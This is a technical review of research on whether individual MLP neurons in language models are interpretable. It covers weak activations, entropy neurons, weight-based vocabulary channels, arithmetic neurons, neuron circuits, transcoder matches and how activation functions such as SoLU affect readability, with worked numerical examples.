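The researchers had thresholded the neurons, so even the broader sample contained only fairly strong activations. If they kept the top 64, a typical neuron would be active on only about 0.3% of tokens. The neurons' themes became less distinct even within that 0.3%, so this kind of threshold doesn't make them monosemantic.

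"The whole range" also means different things in the two papers. Bricken and colleagues divided the range into intervals of equal width, while Shabalin and Piotrowski used groups of equal size. The invented instrument neuron has 200 strong activations and 9,800 weak ones. Suppose its activations go up to 11 and the weak ones are all below 2. With 11 intervals of equal width, nine contain almost nothing but instruments, so the neuron looks fairly interpretable. With ten groups of equal size, nine contain only weak activations and the tenth is four fifths weak, so a judge would usually see no instruments.

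### Curve detectors, where the label held up

Long study doesn't always overturn a label. Elhage and colleagues contrasted their quick inspections with the longer study of curve detectors, a family of neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1. Each neuron seemed to detect curves at one orientation. Cammarata and colleagues supported that label with seven kinds of evidence, each of which made a different alternative less likely.

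| Evidence | Alternative it counts against | Difficulty with text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Images optimised to activate the neuron contain curves | The neuron responds to something that often accompanies curves in photographs | An optimiser can adjust a pixel slightly, but not a word |
| Photographs that activate the neuron contain curves | The neuron often responds to something else | The method works for text, but rare themes need a very large corpus |
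| Drawn curves activate it, while straight lines and sharp corners don't | The neuron responds to any edge, or needs a particular object or texture | Few themes in text have a measurable property like angle or radius |
| As an image rotates, one neuron falls silent and the neuron for the next orientation takes over | The preferred angle is an accident of the examples | Text has no general equivalent of rotation |
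| The weights combine simpler line detectors into a curve | The pattern holds only for the images tested | A neuron in a transformer reads from all earlier layers and, through attention, from other tokens |
| Later neurons for shapes such as circles use the output | The network makes no use of the neuron | Many later components can read what a neuron writes |
| Hand-written weights produce similar responses | The explanation leaves out an essential step | Researchers rarely know the algorithm well enough to write it |

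The evidence is convincing because the seven methods have different weaknesses. Drawings can separate curves from the objects that have them, which photographs alone can't do, and photographs represent what the network normally sees, which drawings might not. The tests can rule out other stimuli that are common and activate the neurons strongly, but not rare ones. The researchers also chose these neurons because they already looked promising, so we can't infer from this case how often a randomly chosen "interpretable" label would hold up under the same tests.

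The closest equivalent for text is the study by Bricken and colleagues of features for Arabic script, Hebrew script, DNA and base64. They could write a program to recognise each of these from its characters, and so check each feature's false alarms and misses over millions of tokens. They also removed each feature to see which predictions got worse, and forced it to a high value to see what the model would write. But they chose these four because they were easy to define, and they note that a feature for text about fantasy games would be much harder to test this way.

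A few neurons in language models respond to a quantity that researchers can vary gradually, like an angle. Some transcoder features in Gemma 3 4B are most active at a certain number of characters into a line, which may help the model predict line breaks. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that seven of eight such features in layer 20 followed the activity of a single neuron as the character count increased. Researchers could move a word along the line and watch one neuron become less active as another becomes more active, much as Cammarata and colleagues rotated their images.

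### Do weak activations matter?

If a label is right about strong activations and wrong about weak ones, its value depends on how much the weak ones affect the model. Bricken and colleagues have a good argument that weak activations have smaller effects in their one-layer model, because a feature's effect on next-token scores is nearly proportional to its activation. They say there are reasons to expect the same in deeper models, but no watertight argument.

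The effect on the final probabilities should fall even faster than the activation. If a neuron changes the scores of the possible next tokens by small amounts $\delta$, the KL divergence between the predictions with and without it is roughly

$$KL \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{Var}(\delta)$$

where the variance weights each token by its probability. Since $\delta$ is proportional to the activation $a$, the divergence grows with $a^2$, and an activation of 8 has about 64 times the effect of an activation of 1. The instrument neuron's strong activations made up only 14% of its total activation. With squared activations they count for about $200 \times 64 = 12{,}800$ against 9,800 for the weak ones, or 57% of the effect. The weak activations matter less by this measure, but 43% is still too much to ignore.

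Weak activations may also arise partly because units fit the model's features imperfectly. Bricken and colleagues suggest that if a learned feature points in a slightly wrong direction, it will respond weakly to things unrelated to its theme. Their Arabic feature behaves this way. Arabic script made up 98% of the tokens on which its activation was above 5, but only 25% of those on which it was barely active. When the researchers weighted tokens by activation, a method they took from the curve-detector work, most of the total came from Arabic text, so it would be misleading to call the feature polysemantic because of its weakest activations.

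The argument against ignoring weak activations is that they occur in many neurons at once. Suppose 46% of the 512 neurons in the one-layer model, or about 235, are active at a token, and each has an activation of 1 and writes a vector of length 1. If the vectors point in unrelated directions, their sum has a length of about $\sqrt{235} \approx 15$, about twice the effect of a single neuron with an activation of 8. If they all point the same way, the length is 235. Activations that are negligible individually can therefore have a large combined effect, especially if the model spreads a feature over many neurons, as the superposition hypothesis proposes.

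The pruning experiments by Shabalin and Piotrowski support both sides. In Gemma 3 4B, the strong activations seem to carry most of what matters for the model's predictions, but only with a trained linear correction. Without it, the layer's output was far off. Some of that error probably came from a normalisation step after the MLP block, which Gemma 3 has and most of the other models in the study lack. But the uncorrected output was also much less accurate than the corrected output in the other models, so the discarded weak activations do contribute to the output. The correction's success doesn't show that they had no effect, because the researchers trained it partly to restore the predictions.

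Weak activations matter more by a separate measurement, which uses the Jacobian of an MLP block. The Jacobian is a table of how much each output of the block would change if each input changed slightly. In late layers of the larger Gemma 3 models, a table built from only the strongest neurons at each token matched the full table better than transcoders did, by 0.1 to 0.2 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. But the transcoder in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B reached only about 0.3, so even with that lead the neurons were well short of 1. The best possible approximation of the same size would have done only a little better, so a few dozen units per token can't capture how the layer responds to small changes. It is unclear how much this matters in practice, because ordinary text may never produce many of those changes.

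Nobody seems to have measured how weak activations affect a model's predictions in neurons whose top examples share a clear theme. One could set such a neuron to zero only when its activation is weak, then only when it is strong, and compare the total change in predictions over a large sample of ordinary text. Weak activations may also be less disorderly than they look. Shabalin and Piotrowski systematically studied only strong ones, but they believe from informal investigation that weak activations, and patterns spread over several tokens, can be as interpretable or more so.

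## What closer study does to neurons labelled uninterpretable

The direct way to find out how many neurons are wrongly labelled uninterpretable is to take neurons that failed a quick inspection, study them for longer, and count how many turn out to have a correct explanation. No published study of language models appears to have done this, although such a test could be in the appendix of a paper about something else. Other studies have found structure in neurons by looking beyond the examples that activate them most strongly, at the weights, the output or the other neurons that fire at the same time. These studies almost never started with neurons already labelled uninterpretable, so they can show that a quick inspection misses structure but not how often.

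### The missing experiment

Researchers could draw 200 neurons labelled uninterpretable at random from one model and give evaluators more evidence about each in a fixed order: examples from the whole range of activation, the output weights, the effects of ablation, and the neurons that tend to fire at the same tokens. After each step, an evaluator would write a rule for the neuron and test it on new text. The step at which a rule first passed would show whether the neuron had needed more time or a different kind of evidence.

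The experiment would also need decoys, and random directions would make good ones, since Bolukbasi and colleagues found that they produce patterns as often as neurons do. Say that evaluators find a passing rule for 20% of the neurons and for 8% of 100 decoys. If neurons with no real explanation pass by luck as often as decoys do, the share $t$ with a real one satisfies

$$0.20 = t + 0.08(1-t)$$

which gives $t \approx 13\%$. At an hour each, the neurons and decoys would take one person about two months, which may be why nobody seems to have done it. An estimate for the whole model would also require restudying neurons that passed.

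Choi and colleagues' descriptions of one last-layer neuron scored from 0.01 to 0.86. This is the closest thing to a documented reversal of an "uninterpretable" label, but it is a single neuron that they used as an illustration.

### Neurons that change the model's confidence

Quick labels depend on what makes a neuron fire, but some neurons have a clear function that is visible only in how they affect the model's output. The best-known examples are entropy neurons. Entropy measures how spread out the model's next-token probabilities are, from low when the model is nearly certain to high when many tokens are about equally likely.

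After the last layer, a normalisation step rescales the residual stream to a roughly constant size, and the unembedding matrix then turns the stream into a score for each possible next token. The matrix maps some directions in the stream almost to zero, and these directions together make up its effective null space. A neuron that writes in one of them makes the stream longer, so the normalisation shrinks everything else by more. The neuron seems to do nothing because it neither promotes nor suppresses any particular token.

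Suppose the stream is $(3, 1, 0)$ and the normalisation divides it by its length. The scores for "cat" and "dog" are then four times the first and second normalised numbers. The length is $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.16$, so the scores are 3.79 and 1.26. If these are the only two tokens, "cat" gets a probability of 93%. Now a neuron adds 4 to the third number, which neither score uses. The length rises to $\sqrt{26} \approx 5.10$ and the scores fall to 2.35 and 0.78. The model still predicts "cat", but with a probability of 83%.

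*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) separates the two routes by comparing a neuron's total effect on the output (TE) with its direct effect (DE), the part that doesn't pass through the normalisation. The measure is

$$1 - \frac{DE}{TE}$$

In the example, the direct effect is zero, so the measure is 1. For a neuron that mainly boosts one token, the measure would be near 0, even if the neuron writes a large vector that also affects the normalisation. In GPT-2 Small, the neurons with the largest share of their output in the null space had the largest effects through the normalisation. The last layer of LLaMA2 7B also has a distinct group of such neurons, so they occur in more than one family of models.

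This is good evidence about the role of these neurons, but it doesn't show when they fire. A person who knows that a neuron lowers the model's confidence may still find no theme in its top 20 texts, so the neuron could fail the 2022 test again. These neurons can be identified by their output weights, without an earlier label. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) instead looked for neurons that fire on the same inputs in GPT-2 models trained from five different random starts, on the hypothesis that these are more likely to be monosemantic. The neurons it selected are therefore probably easier to interpret than most.

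### Reading a neuron's weights

A label based on top examples can change with the corpus, but a neuron's weights are the same whatever text it sees. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, multiply a weight vector $w$ by the unembedding matrix $U$, which gives one score per token in the vocabulary. They then calculate the kurtosis of these scores, the average of

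$$\left(\frac{z_i - \mu}{\sigma}\right)^4$$

where $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of all the scores. Kurtosis is high when a few tokens stand far apart from the rest. If 10 tokens out of 1,000 score 10 and the others score 0, it is about 98, compared with 3 for a bell curve.

Avrahamy and colleagues first checked that kurtosis is related to having a single meaning, using neurons that other researchers had already identified as strongly promoting one concept. The median such neuron had a higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons from the same layers in Llama-2-7B, and 95% in OLMo-7B. They then reasoned that a polysemantic neuron with low kurtosis might be a mixture of several directions with high kurtosis.

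Their method, ROTATE, searches for these directions. It rotates $w$ into a new vector $v$ that minimises

$$-\lambda \log\big(1 + \text{Kurt}(vU)\big) + 1 - \cos(w, v)$$

The first term rewards high kurtosis, the rest penalises moving away from the original weights, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. The method then masks the tokens that stood out most and searches again, 50 times for each weight vector. The results are the neuron's "vocabulary channels".

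Avrahamy and colleagues tested the channels on 100 random neurons from each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B-it and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A language model described each channel, then wrote 40 texts that fit the description and 40 that didn't. A channel passed if the neuron was significantly more active on the texts that fit. Between 46% and 71% passed, depending on the layer, compared with 33–49% for sparse autoencoder features and 17–25% for a random baseline. In another test, a judge saw a text that strongly activated the neuron and had to choose the right channel's description from five options. The judge succeeded 49–60% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing.

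They also removed single channels from a neuron's input weights. The neuron's activation fell towards zero on texts assigned to that channel and hardly changed on others. This is partly due to the set-up. They assigned each text to the channel it was most aligned with, so removing that channel is bound to lower the activation more than removing another. The output side gives cleaner evidence. When the model wrote out what a neuron's output vector contained, removing a channel cut the frequency of that channel's own tokens by 87–90%, while removing a different channel raised it slightly.

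These are some of the most relevant results available because the neurons were sampled at random. Nobody gave these neurons a quick inspection, but if the rates from 2022 apply here, most would have failed one. The tests are lenient, though, because a description can beat neutral text while covering only a small part of what a neuron responds to. The texts in the matching test came from the 1,000 strongest activations out of two million tokens, so the results concern only the top 0.05%.

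The comparison with the existing descriptions by Choi and colleagues used texts somewhat further down the activation ranking, between 100th and 500th. A judge preferred the descriptions built from channels 63–69% of the time. These descriptions combine up to 25 channels from each of two input vectors, and every text in the comparison activated the neuron, so the judge had no reason to penalise a description for being too broad.

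Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, used the weights of GPT-2 Small to find first-layer neurons that respond to a general property of the preceding text. What such a neuron receives from the context depends on attention heads, which average information over earlier tokens. The weight each token gets in that average depends on a total over the whole text, and so normally can't be worked out from the model's weights alone. Gibson found that for six heads this total varies little between ordinary texts, and took its value from a single calibration text. The heads' combined contribution to a neuron is then approximately

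$$\sum_i p_i\, c(x_i)$$

where $p_i$ depends on the position of token $i$, and $c(x_i)$ is a fixed amount for each token in the vocabulary. The amounts show what the neuron is looking for. The tokens that push neuron 704 up the most include "favour", "Labour" and "BBC", and those that push it down include "favor", "mom" and "Texas". The neuron evidently distinguishes Commonwealth from American English, although it never fired on the calibration text.

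On 1,000 random texts, the approximation had a median correlation of 0.95 with the six heads' real contribution across the selected neurons. It did worse on the Bible, which has an unusual proportion of common function words. The high correlation validates the approximation more than the labels, which come from reading the token lists and a few example texts.

Someone who inspected a neuron like this quickly could easily label it uninterpretable, because the highlighted token may be any word and the evidence is spread over the text before it. The 64-token excerpts that OpenAI gave GPT-4 might contain no British spelling. However, Gibson selected neurons for their sensitivity to context and didn't check how anyone had labelled them before. The analysis also covers only the first layer of a small model, and it is harder to apply to models with rotary position encoding, which most current models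 use.

### Sorting one neuron's activations into themes

Longer study won't produce a single rule for a neuron that responds to several unrelated themes. Shabalin and Piotrowski, who also work on this problem, note that Dreyer and colleagues (2024), Kopf and colleagues, and Liu and colleagues all handle such neurons by splitting each neuron's activations into clusters.

They give a good example of why one neuron may be too little to look at. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 respond to that word, and none of them is a "red" neuron:

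- Neuron 5039 fires on "red" but also on "transparent", "visible" and "display".
- Neuron 7405 fires on various colours and on the word "color".
- Neuron 10102 fires on tokens that sound alike, such as "red", "ted" and "teddy".

Ablation suggests that neurons 5039 and 7405 together help the model predict "red", which is the obvious thing they have in common, though someone who inspected neuron 5039 alone would probably label it uninterpretable. One of the researchers' transcoders had learned two features that fire only on the token "red" and whose output directions are roughly weighted sums of a few neurons. For one of these features, neuron 5039 alone gives a cosine similarity of 0.73 (1 would be a perfect match), and adding neuron 7405 and two weaker neurons raises this to 0.85.

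Shabalin and Piotrowski call this weak evidence, and it comes from a single prompt. In a different transcoder, the feature that matches neuron 5039 mixes "red" and "transparent", as the neuron does.

For each of 50 random neurons from the same layer, they also sorted tokens into 16 clusters according to which other neurons were active at the same time. A judge then saw ten texts from each of two clusters and had to place a further text in the right one. It was correct 93% of the time, against 50% for guessing. In a harder version, the judge had to match a cluster to texts from the four other neurons most closely associated with that cluster, and was correct 76% of the time.

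A typical neuron's activations divide into groups that a reader can tell apart, but it is less clear how much we can learn about the neuron from this. Any method that puts similar texts together will produce groups that are easy to distinguish, and the activations of a random direction might divide just as cleanly. Shabalin and Piotrowski also mention, from informal experience, that some of a neuron's activations don't belong to any theme, so even a long list of themes would leave some out.

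### Neurons that make sense as a group

Neurons can also become readable once someone knows what task they perform. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" They found that the model first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. It uses the same addition mechanism for hours, weekdays and plain sums.

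To find the neurons responsible, they first searched for a small set of directions in the residual stream that carries the answer. They trained the set so that copying the stream's values along these directions from one prompt into another would change the answer accordingly. Then they measured what share of each layer-18 neuron's output vector $d$ lies within this set, using

$$\omega = \frac{\lVert Rd \rVert}{\lVert d \rVert}$$

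where $R$ projects a vector onto the directions. For plain addition, 28 of the layer's 14,336 neurons had a value above 0.4.

When Feucht and colleagues plotted the activations of these neurons against the sum, they saw waves that repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. A period-10 neuron responds the same way to 06:00, 16:00 and June. One of the two period-2 neurons responds to odd sums and the other to even ones. Removing just those two neurons makes the model put more probability on neighbouring answers of the wrong parity.

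One can picture a wave with period $T$ as a clock with $T$ hours, on which the number $n$ is at the angle $2\pi n/T$. For "four hours after 18:00", the sum is 22, so the 10-hour clock should point to 2 and the 2-hour clock to "even". Each neuron contributes an arrow whose length depends on its activation, and the arrows for one clock add up to an arrow at the correct angle. Most of the neurons therefore don't represent an answer individually. Each has a pattern that can be described but is useful only in combination with others.

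Shabalin and Piotrowski repeated the analysis with transcoder features. In one of the three transcoders they examined, 87 features write to the same directions, and 63 of those features are closely aligned with neurons.

| Removed from layer 18 | Accuracy on addition |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 94–95% |
| The 28 addition neurons | 24% |
| All neurons except those 28 | 86% |
| All 87 transcoder features | 30.6% |
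| Only the 63 features closely aligned with neurons | 75.2% |
| Only the other 24 features | No noticeable change |

The drop to 30.6% thus requires removing all 87 features. Shabalin and Piotrowski regard the 24 loosely aligned ones as artefacts of incomplete training, because removing them alone has no visible effect. Yet removing them along with the other 63 lowers the result by 45 points more than removing the 63 alone. Perhaps the 24 carry a weak copy of the same information, which matters only once the main copy has been removed.

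A quick inspection might fail on these neurons. Their top texts might contain years, times and prices with nothing in common except the last digit, and an evaluator who wasn't thinking about arithmetic would probably label them only as "numbers". This is a guess, because Feucht and colleagues chose the neurons by what they write rather than by their top texts. Choi and colleagues have published descriptions of every neuron in the instruction-tuned version of the same model. Looking up these 28 would be easy and would show whether automated labelling had missed them, assuming that the tuning left their behaviour mostly intact.

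Researchers can also look for groups of neurons without having a task in mind. According to Avrahamy and colleagues, Shafran and colleagues (2025) used MLP activations to find combinations of neurons that represent concepts, and steered a model more effectively with these combinations than with sparse autoencoder features.

### Circuits made of neurons

Circuit tracing starts from a behaviour and looks for the parts of the model that produce it. Arora and colleagues measured how well a set of neurons $C$ accounts for the choice between a singular and a plural verb by fixing all other neurons at their average activations. If $m$ is the gap between the scores of the right and wrong verb, then

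$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $M$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ means that every neuron is fixed. With a gap of 4 in the full model, 0.5 with everything fixed and 3.8 for the circuit, faithfulness is $3.3/3.5 \approx 0.94$. About 200 neurons achieved near-perfect faithfulness, and fixing those 200 removed nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb.

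The neuron circuit is roughly as compact as a circuit of sparse autoencoder features. Researchers had largely dismissed neurons as a basis for circuits, and this result overturned that view. Arora and colleagues got this result by changing the method in two ways, without changing the neurons. They avoided the MLP block's outputs, which earlier comparisons had used and which require much larger circuits. They also replaced the usual way of estimating each neuron's importance with a less noisy one.

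However, the verdict concerned usefulness for tracing circuits, so it is weak evidence about whether each of the 200 neurons has a readable meaning. Usefulness and readability can differ greatly, as in Shabalin and Piotrowski's search for neurons that contribute to expressions of distress in Gemma 3 27B. They traced about 100 candidates at each of four positions in a prompt, and a language model selected the 41 whose behaviour seemed likely to change under emotional pressure. Reversing and amplifying the output of these 41 neurons reduced the share of conversations with a high distress rating from 66% to 31%.

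Some of the 41 neurons are easy to interpret, such as one that fires on "apologies" and "apologize". Another is labelled "emotional markers", but two of its four displayed texts are the dates and times of events. It would have been very unlikely to get that label without the circuit as context. The neuron may contribute to distress, or the language model may have applied the label too loosely because it was looking for emotion. The intervention can't distinguish these possibilities because it changed all 41 neurons together.

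### Transcoder features that track single neurons

Transcoders learn their own features, which need not align with the neuron basis. If many of these features still line up with single neurons, that is evidence that those neurons are natural units of the computation. Shabalin and Piotrowski call a feature a "neuron feature" if its input and output directions both closely match those of one neuron.

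In the second half of the layers, such features made up more than half of all active features in seven of 13 transcoders. The share ranged from 14% in a transcoder for Qwen 1.7B to 59% in one for Gemma 3 4B. It was usually lower in the first half of the layers and close to zero in the earliest layers of Gemma 3 4B. The researchers suggest that neurons there may be more polysemantic.

Matching a transcoder feature isn't enough to make a neuron interpretable. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, 93% of neurons had at least one feature with a similar output direction once the transcoder was large enough, so matching alone would classify nearly every neuron in the layer as interpretable. A matched feature also fired only about a third as often as its neuron, usually at tokens where the neuron was strongly active. The features therefore describe strong activations better than the rest of the range, and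 they can have the same mixture of themes as the neuron, as the feature matching neuron 5039 did. All the interpretability scores in the study come from automated tests, with no systematic human evaluation.

### Would more effort make most neurons interpretable?

An optimistic reading of these results is that most neurons would turn out to be interpretable with enough work, since researchers who worked harder found structure that a quick look would have missed.

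Many of the successes are selected cases. The addition neurons, the entropy neurons and Gibson's context neurons all entered the literature because they had the property that the method was designed to find. Knowing what 28 neurons in a layer do tells us very little about the other 14,308. The channels and clusters came from random neurons, which is good evidence that structure isn't limited to showcase examples. But in those random samples, between 29% and 54% of the channels failed a lenient test, and the judge matched 40–51% of strongly activating texts to the wrong description.

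The studies of random samples also used a looser standard for an explanation. Elhage and colleagues asked for one rule, while these methods allow 16 clusters or 50 channels per weight vector. If a neuron has three themes, the 2022 verdict of "no single rule" is still correct. A list of three themes seems good enough if it lets people predict the neuron's behaviour on new text, but a study should then report how many themes its explanations use, because a layer whose neurons have two themes each is much easier to understand than one whose neurons have 16.

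People also tend to mistake evidence that a neuron matters for evidence that someone understands it. Mu and Andreas measured how accurate their two models were on inputs that activated each neuron. Accuracy was higher when the better-explained neurons were active in the image classifier (a correlation of 0.31), but lower in the text model (−0.60). So the neurons that are easiest to explain aren't necessarily the ones that help a model predict correctly. Still, researchers can use causal evidence to decide where to look and which hypothesis to try. Feucht and colleagues started with a causal search and found neurons whose behaviour they could plot and describe.

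Superposition is the strongest reason to doubt that longer study will make these neurons interpretable. If a layer spreads some features over many neurons, part of each neuron's activity belongs to patterns that exist only across the group, and studying one neuron for longer can't reveal a theme in that part. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) reports clear examples of superposition in real language models, alongside monosemantic and polysemantic neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski say it also found more computation in superposition in early layers, which fits the scarcity of neuron features there.

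Learned features can be used to study what single neurons can't explain, but only if the features reflect the model rather than the training run, and the evidence on that is mixed. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained two transcoders with a million features each from different random starts, only about 22,000 features recurred in both. That is close to the number of neuron directions in the layer, 20,480, and about half of the recurring features matched one of these directions. With a different type of transcoder, about 67,000 of 262,000 features recurred, and most of them didn't match any neuron. The unmatched features could be the part of the model's computation that single neurons don't explain, but nobody has yet worked out what they are.

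## How activation functions compare

The studies described so far used models with different activation functions. Bricken and colleagues trained their one-layer model with ReLU, GPT-2 uses GeLU, and Llama and Gemma have gated neurons. If neurons seem easier to read in one of these models than in another, the activation function may be the reason, but so may the model's size, its training data or the placement of its normalisation steps. Few of the available comparisons change only the activation function.

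### What each function does to a neuron's input

Three common functions act on one number at a time:

$$\text{ReLU}(x) = \max(0, x) \qquad \text{GeLU}(x) \approx x \cdot \text{sigmoid}(1.7x) \qquad \text{SiLU}(x) = x \cdot \text{sigmoid}(x)$$

The sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-z})$, rises smoothly from 0 to 1. SiLU also goes by the name Swish.

| Input | ReLU | GeLU | SiLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −3 | 0 | −0.02 | −0.14 |
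| −1 | 0 | −0.15 | −0.27 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.98 | 2.86 |

A ReLU neuron is always clearly on or off, while GeLU and SiLU neurons need a cut-off to separate on from off. This difference matters less for top dataset examples, because all three functions leave large positive inputs almost unchanged.

A gated neuron's activation is $\sigma(g)\,u$, where $g$ and $u$ are its two readings of the residual stream. Researchers call the design SwiGLU if $\sigma$ is SiLU and GeGLU if it is GeLU.

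With SoLU, a neuron's activation also depends on the other neurons in its layer. Elhage and colleagues took the formula for GeLU and replaced the sigmoid with softmax, which divides a total of 1 among all the neurons:

$$\text{SoLU}(x)_i = x_i \cdot \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

Suppose four neurons have the inputs (4, 1, 4, 1). The softmax gives about 0.476 for each 4 and 0.024 for each 1, and multiplying these by the inputs gives activations of about (1.9, 0.02, 1.9, 0.02). The inputs (1, 0, 1, 0) become about (0.37, 0, 0.37, 0). An input of 1 yields 0.37 when the other inputs are weak, but only 0.02 when two of them are strong.

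The effect is much larger in a layer of realistic size. Take 1,000 neurons, and let one have an input of 12 and the rest 0. That neuron keeps almost all of its input, with an activation of 11.9. If instead 100 neurons have an input of 4 each, their activations fall to 0.034. A feature that the model spreads over many neurons almost disappears, while a feature with its own neuron survives. (In the larger models of Elhage and colleagues, a neuron competed only with the part of the layer on the same chip, which had no obvious effect on readability in informal experiments.)

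### What LayerNorm puts back

SoLU's performance cost, equivalent to a model 30–50% smaller, was greater in larger models. The extra LayerNorm that removed it subtracts the mean of the layer's activations and divides by their standard deviation. (It usually also has a few learned constants, which don't matter here.)

For (0.37, 0, 0.37, 0), the mean is about 0.18 and every value is 0.18 away from it, so the result is (1, −1, 1, −1). For (1.9, 0.02, 1.9, 0.02), the mean is about 0.96 and every value is 0.94 away from it, so the result is the same, and the weaker pattern ends up as large as the stronger one. In the layer of 1,000, the 100 neurons that had dropped to 0.034 rise to 3 each.

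The 60% rate for SoLU models is harder to interpret because the evaluators looked at activations before the LayerNorm, while the rest of the model receives them after it. A neuron can look interpretable in the activations they inspected even though the model makes full use of the features that SoLU shrank, which are spread across many neurons.

Elhage and colleagues also point out that the denominator of the softmax has no effect on these models' predictions. It is the same for every neuron in the layer, so LayerNorm cancels it:

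$$\text{LN}(\text{SoLU}(x)) = \text{LN}(x \cdot e^{x})$$

A model with $x \cdot e^x$ as its activation function would make the same predictions as one with SoLU. The exponential that remains exaggerates differences between neurons at the same token. Inputs of 4 and 1 become 218 and 2.7, so a strong neuron still far outweighs weak ones. But when no neuron is strong, nothing suppresses the weak ones.

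Elhage and colleagues suspect that SoLU models have two tiers of features: some have their own neurons and dominate whenever they are present, while others are spread over many neurons and have a large effect only when no dominant feature is active. To look for the spread-out features, they collected texts across the full range of activation for a variety of neurons, measuring activation both before and after the LayerNorm. For neurons that seemed interpretable, many more texts failed to fit the neuron's theme when activation was measured after the LayerNorm than before it, especially at weak activations.

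One of the authors then made a rough count for a single neuron, which responds to the words "left" and "right", particularly in descriptions of body parts. He sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fit that theme. At low activations, unrelated examples were much more common after the LayerNorm than before it. The authors warn that he knew which set each example came from, which may have biased the count, but they found the effect too striking to dismiss. The count is good evidence that this neuron is mixed, but it doesn't show how many of the SoLU neurons that passed the quick test are mixed in the same way.

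"Softmax Linear Units" also treats the recovery in performance as circumstantial evidence for superposition, since the models did well again once LayerNorm let through features spread across many neurons. However, LayerNorm may have helped simply by making the models easier to train. The researchers originally added it because they thought SoLU's activations had the wrong scale for training, and a layer whose output varies between 11.9 and 0.034 could well be hard to train whether or not it uses superposition.

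### Why sparse activation is not enough

Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron was active at a time, which left no room for superposition, and some neurons still weren't cleanly interpretable. So more competition between neurons may not make them fully monosemantic, even if some competition makes them easier to read.

Their toy example with one on-off neuron and four features shows why. It extends easily to $n$ equally common features, each followed by its own next token. If the neuron fires on $k$ of them, the model has to choose among $k$ tokens when the neuron is on and among $n-k$ when it is off, so its average loss is

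$$L = \frac{k}{n}\ln k + \frac{n-k}{n}\ln(n-k)$$

With four features, this gives the losses described earlier, about 0.8 for $k=1$ and 0.7 for $k=2$. With 100 features, the loss is 4.55 if the neuron fires on one feature and 3.91 if it fires on 50. The loss is lowest when the neuron splits the features in half, whether or not the features in each half have anything in common.

The argument rests on several assumptions, and some matter more than others.

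Training favours a neuron that mixes features only if the features are about equally common. If A occurs half the time and B, C and D a sixth of the time each, a neuron that fires only on A has a loss of 0.55, against 0.61 for one that fires on A and B, so training favours the monosemantic neuron. We might therefore expect very common features to get monosemantic neurons even in a model that mixes the rest.

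Features also have to outnumber neurons. With four neurons, one active at a time, each of the four features could have its own, and the loss would be zero. A real layer has thousands of neurons, but the number of distinct things that help predict text is probably far larger.

The assumption that the neuron is either on or off matters less, because a neuron with graded activations could be even harder to interpret. It could output 0 for A, 1 for B, 2 for C and 3 for D, and the output weights could turn these four levels into four different predictions. The loss would then be close to zero, and the neuron would respond to three unrelated things.

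The features also have to be mutually exclusive, and the training objective has to be cross-entropy, the usual one for language models. Bricken and colleagues note that under squared error a mixed neuron and a clean one can do equally well. They tie exactly in the toy example. If the neuron fires only on A, the model makes no error a quarter of the time and otherwise gives three tokens a probability of 1/3 each, for a squared error of 2/3 and an average of 0.5. If it fires on A and B, the model always gives two tokens a probability of 1/2 each, also for an error of 0.5. The sparse autoencoders that Bricken and colleagues train use squared error, so they don't face the same pressure to mix features.

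This is consistent with the SoLU result, because an architecture that can't make a model *fully* monosemantic may still make more of its neurons interpretable. The toy example also doesn't show how large the improvement could be.

### ReLU models and neurons that never fire

ReLU neurons are exactly zero when inactive, so researchers can study every activation without choosing a cut-off. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) did this in *Neurons in Large Language Models* for OPT, Meta's family of models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters.

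In some layers of the 66-billion-parameter model, over 70% of neurons were "dead", meaning they never fired in a test on more than 20 million tokens of encyclopedia articles, code, court documents, medical abstracts and other text. All the dead neurons were in the first half of the network, and larger models had more of them. The neurons that did fire also fired less often in larger models, especially in layers with many dead neurons.

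When a layer has dead neurons, a reported interpretable share could refer to all its neurons or only to those that fire. Suppose 70% of a layer's neurons never fire and 35% of the rest have a readable theme. Then 35% of the neurons that fire are interpretable, but only 10.5% of all neurons are. A random sample of 60 would contain only about 18 neurons that fire, so the standard error of the 35% would be 11 percentage points, compared with 6 if all 60 fired.

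The corpus also affects which neurons count as dead. A neuron that fires on average once in 100 million tokens has an 82% chance of staying silent over 20 million. Voita and colleagues acknowledge that some of the "dead" neurons may respond to patterns too rare to appear in their corpus. Such a neuron could have a very narrow and readable theme, so excluding all silent neurons might remove some of the easiest to explain.

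Effectively unused neurons are easier to miss in a GeLU model. A neuron whose input is always negative still has tiny non-zero activations, so it has 20 top texts, chosen by differences that hardly affect the model. An evaluator would probably find no theme in those texts and label the neuron uninterpretable, when "effectively unused" would be more accurate.

Voita and colleagues then looked for neurons that detect particular tokens. A neuron qualified if one to five tokens accounted for at least 95% of its activations and it fired at least 95% of the time those tokens appeared. This test is far stricter than the one from 2022 because it covers all of a neuron's activations, including weak ones, and checks that the neuron fires on text that fits the description.

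The largest model had 5,351 such neurons, or about 0.2% of the neurons in its 64 layers of 36,864 each. Most respond to variants of one word, such as "weather" with and without a capital letter or a leading space. No single layer covers more than about 1,500 tokens, but together the layers cover over 10,000.

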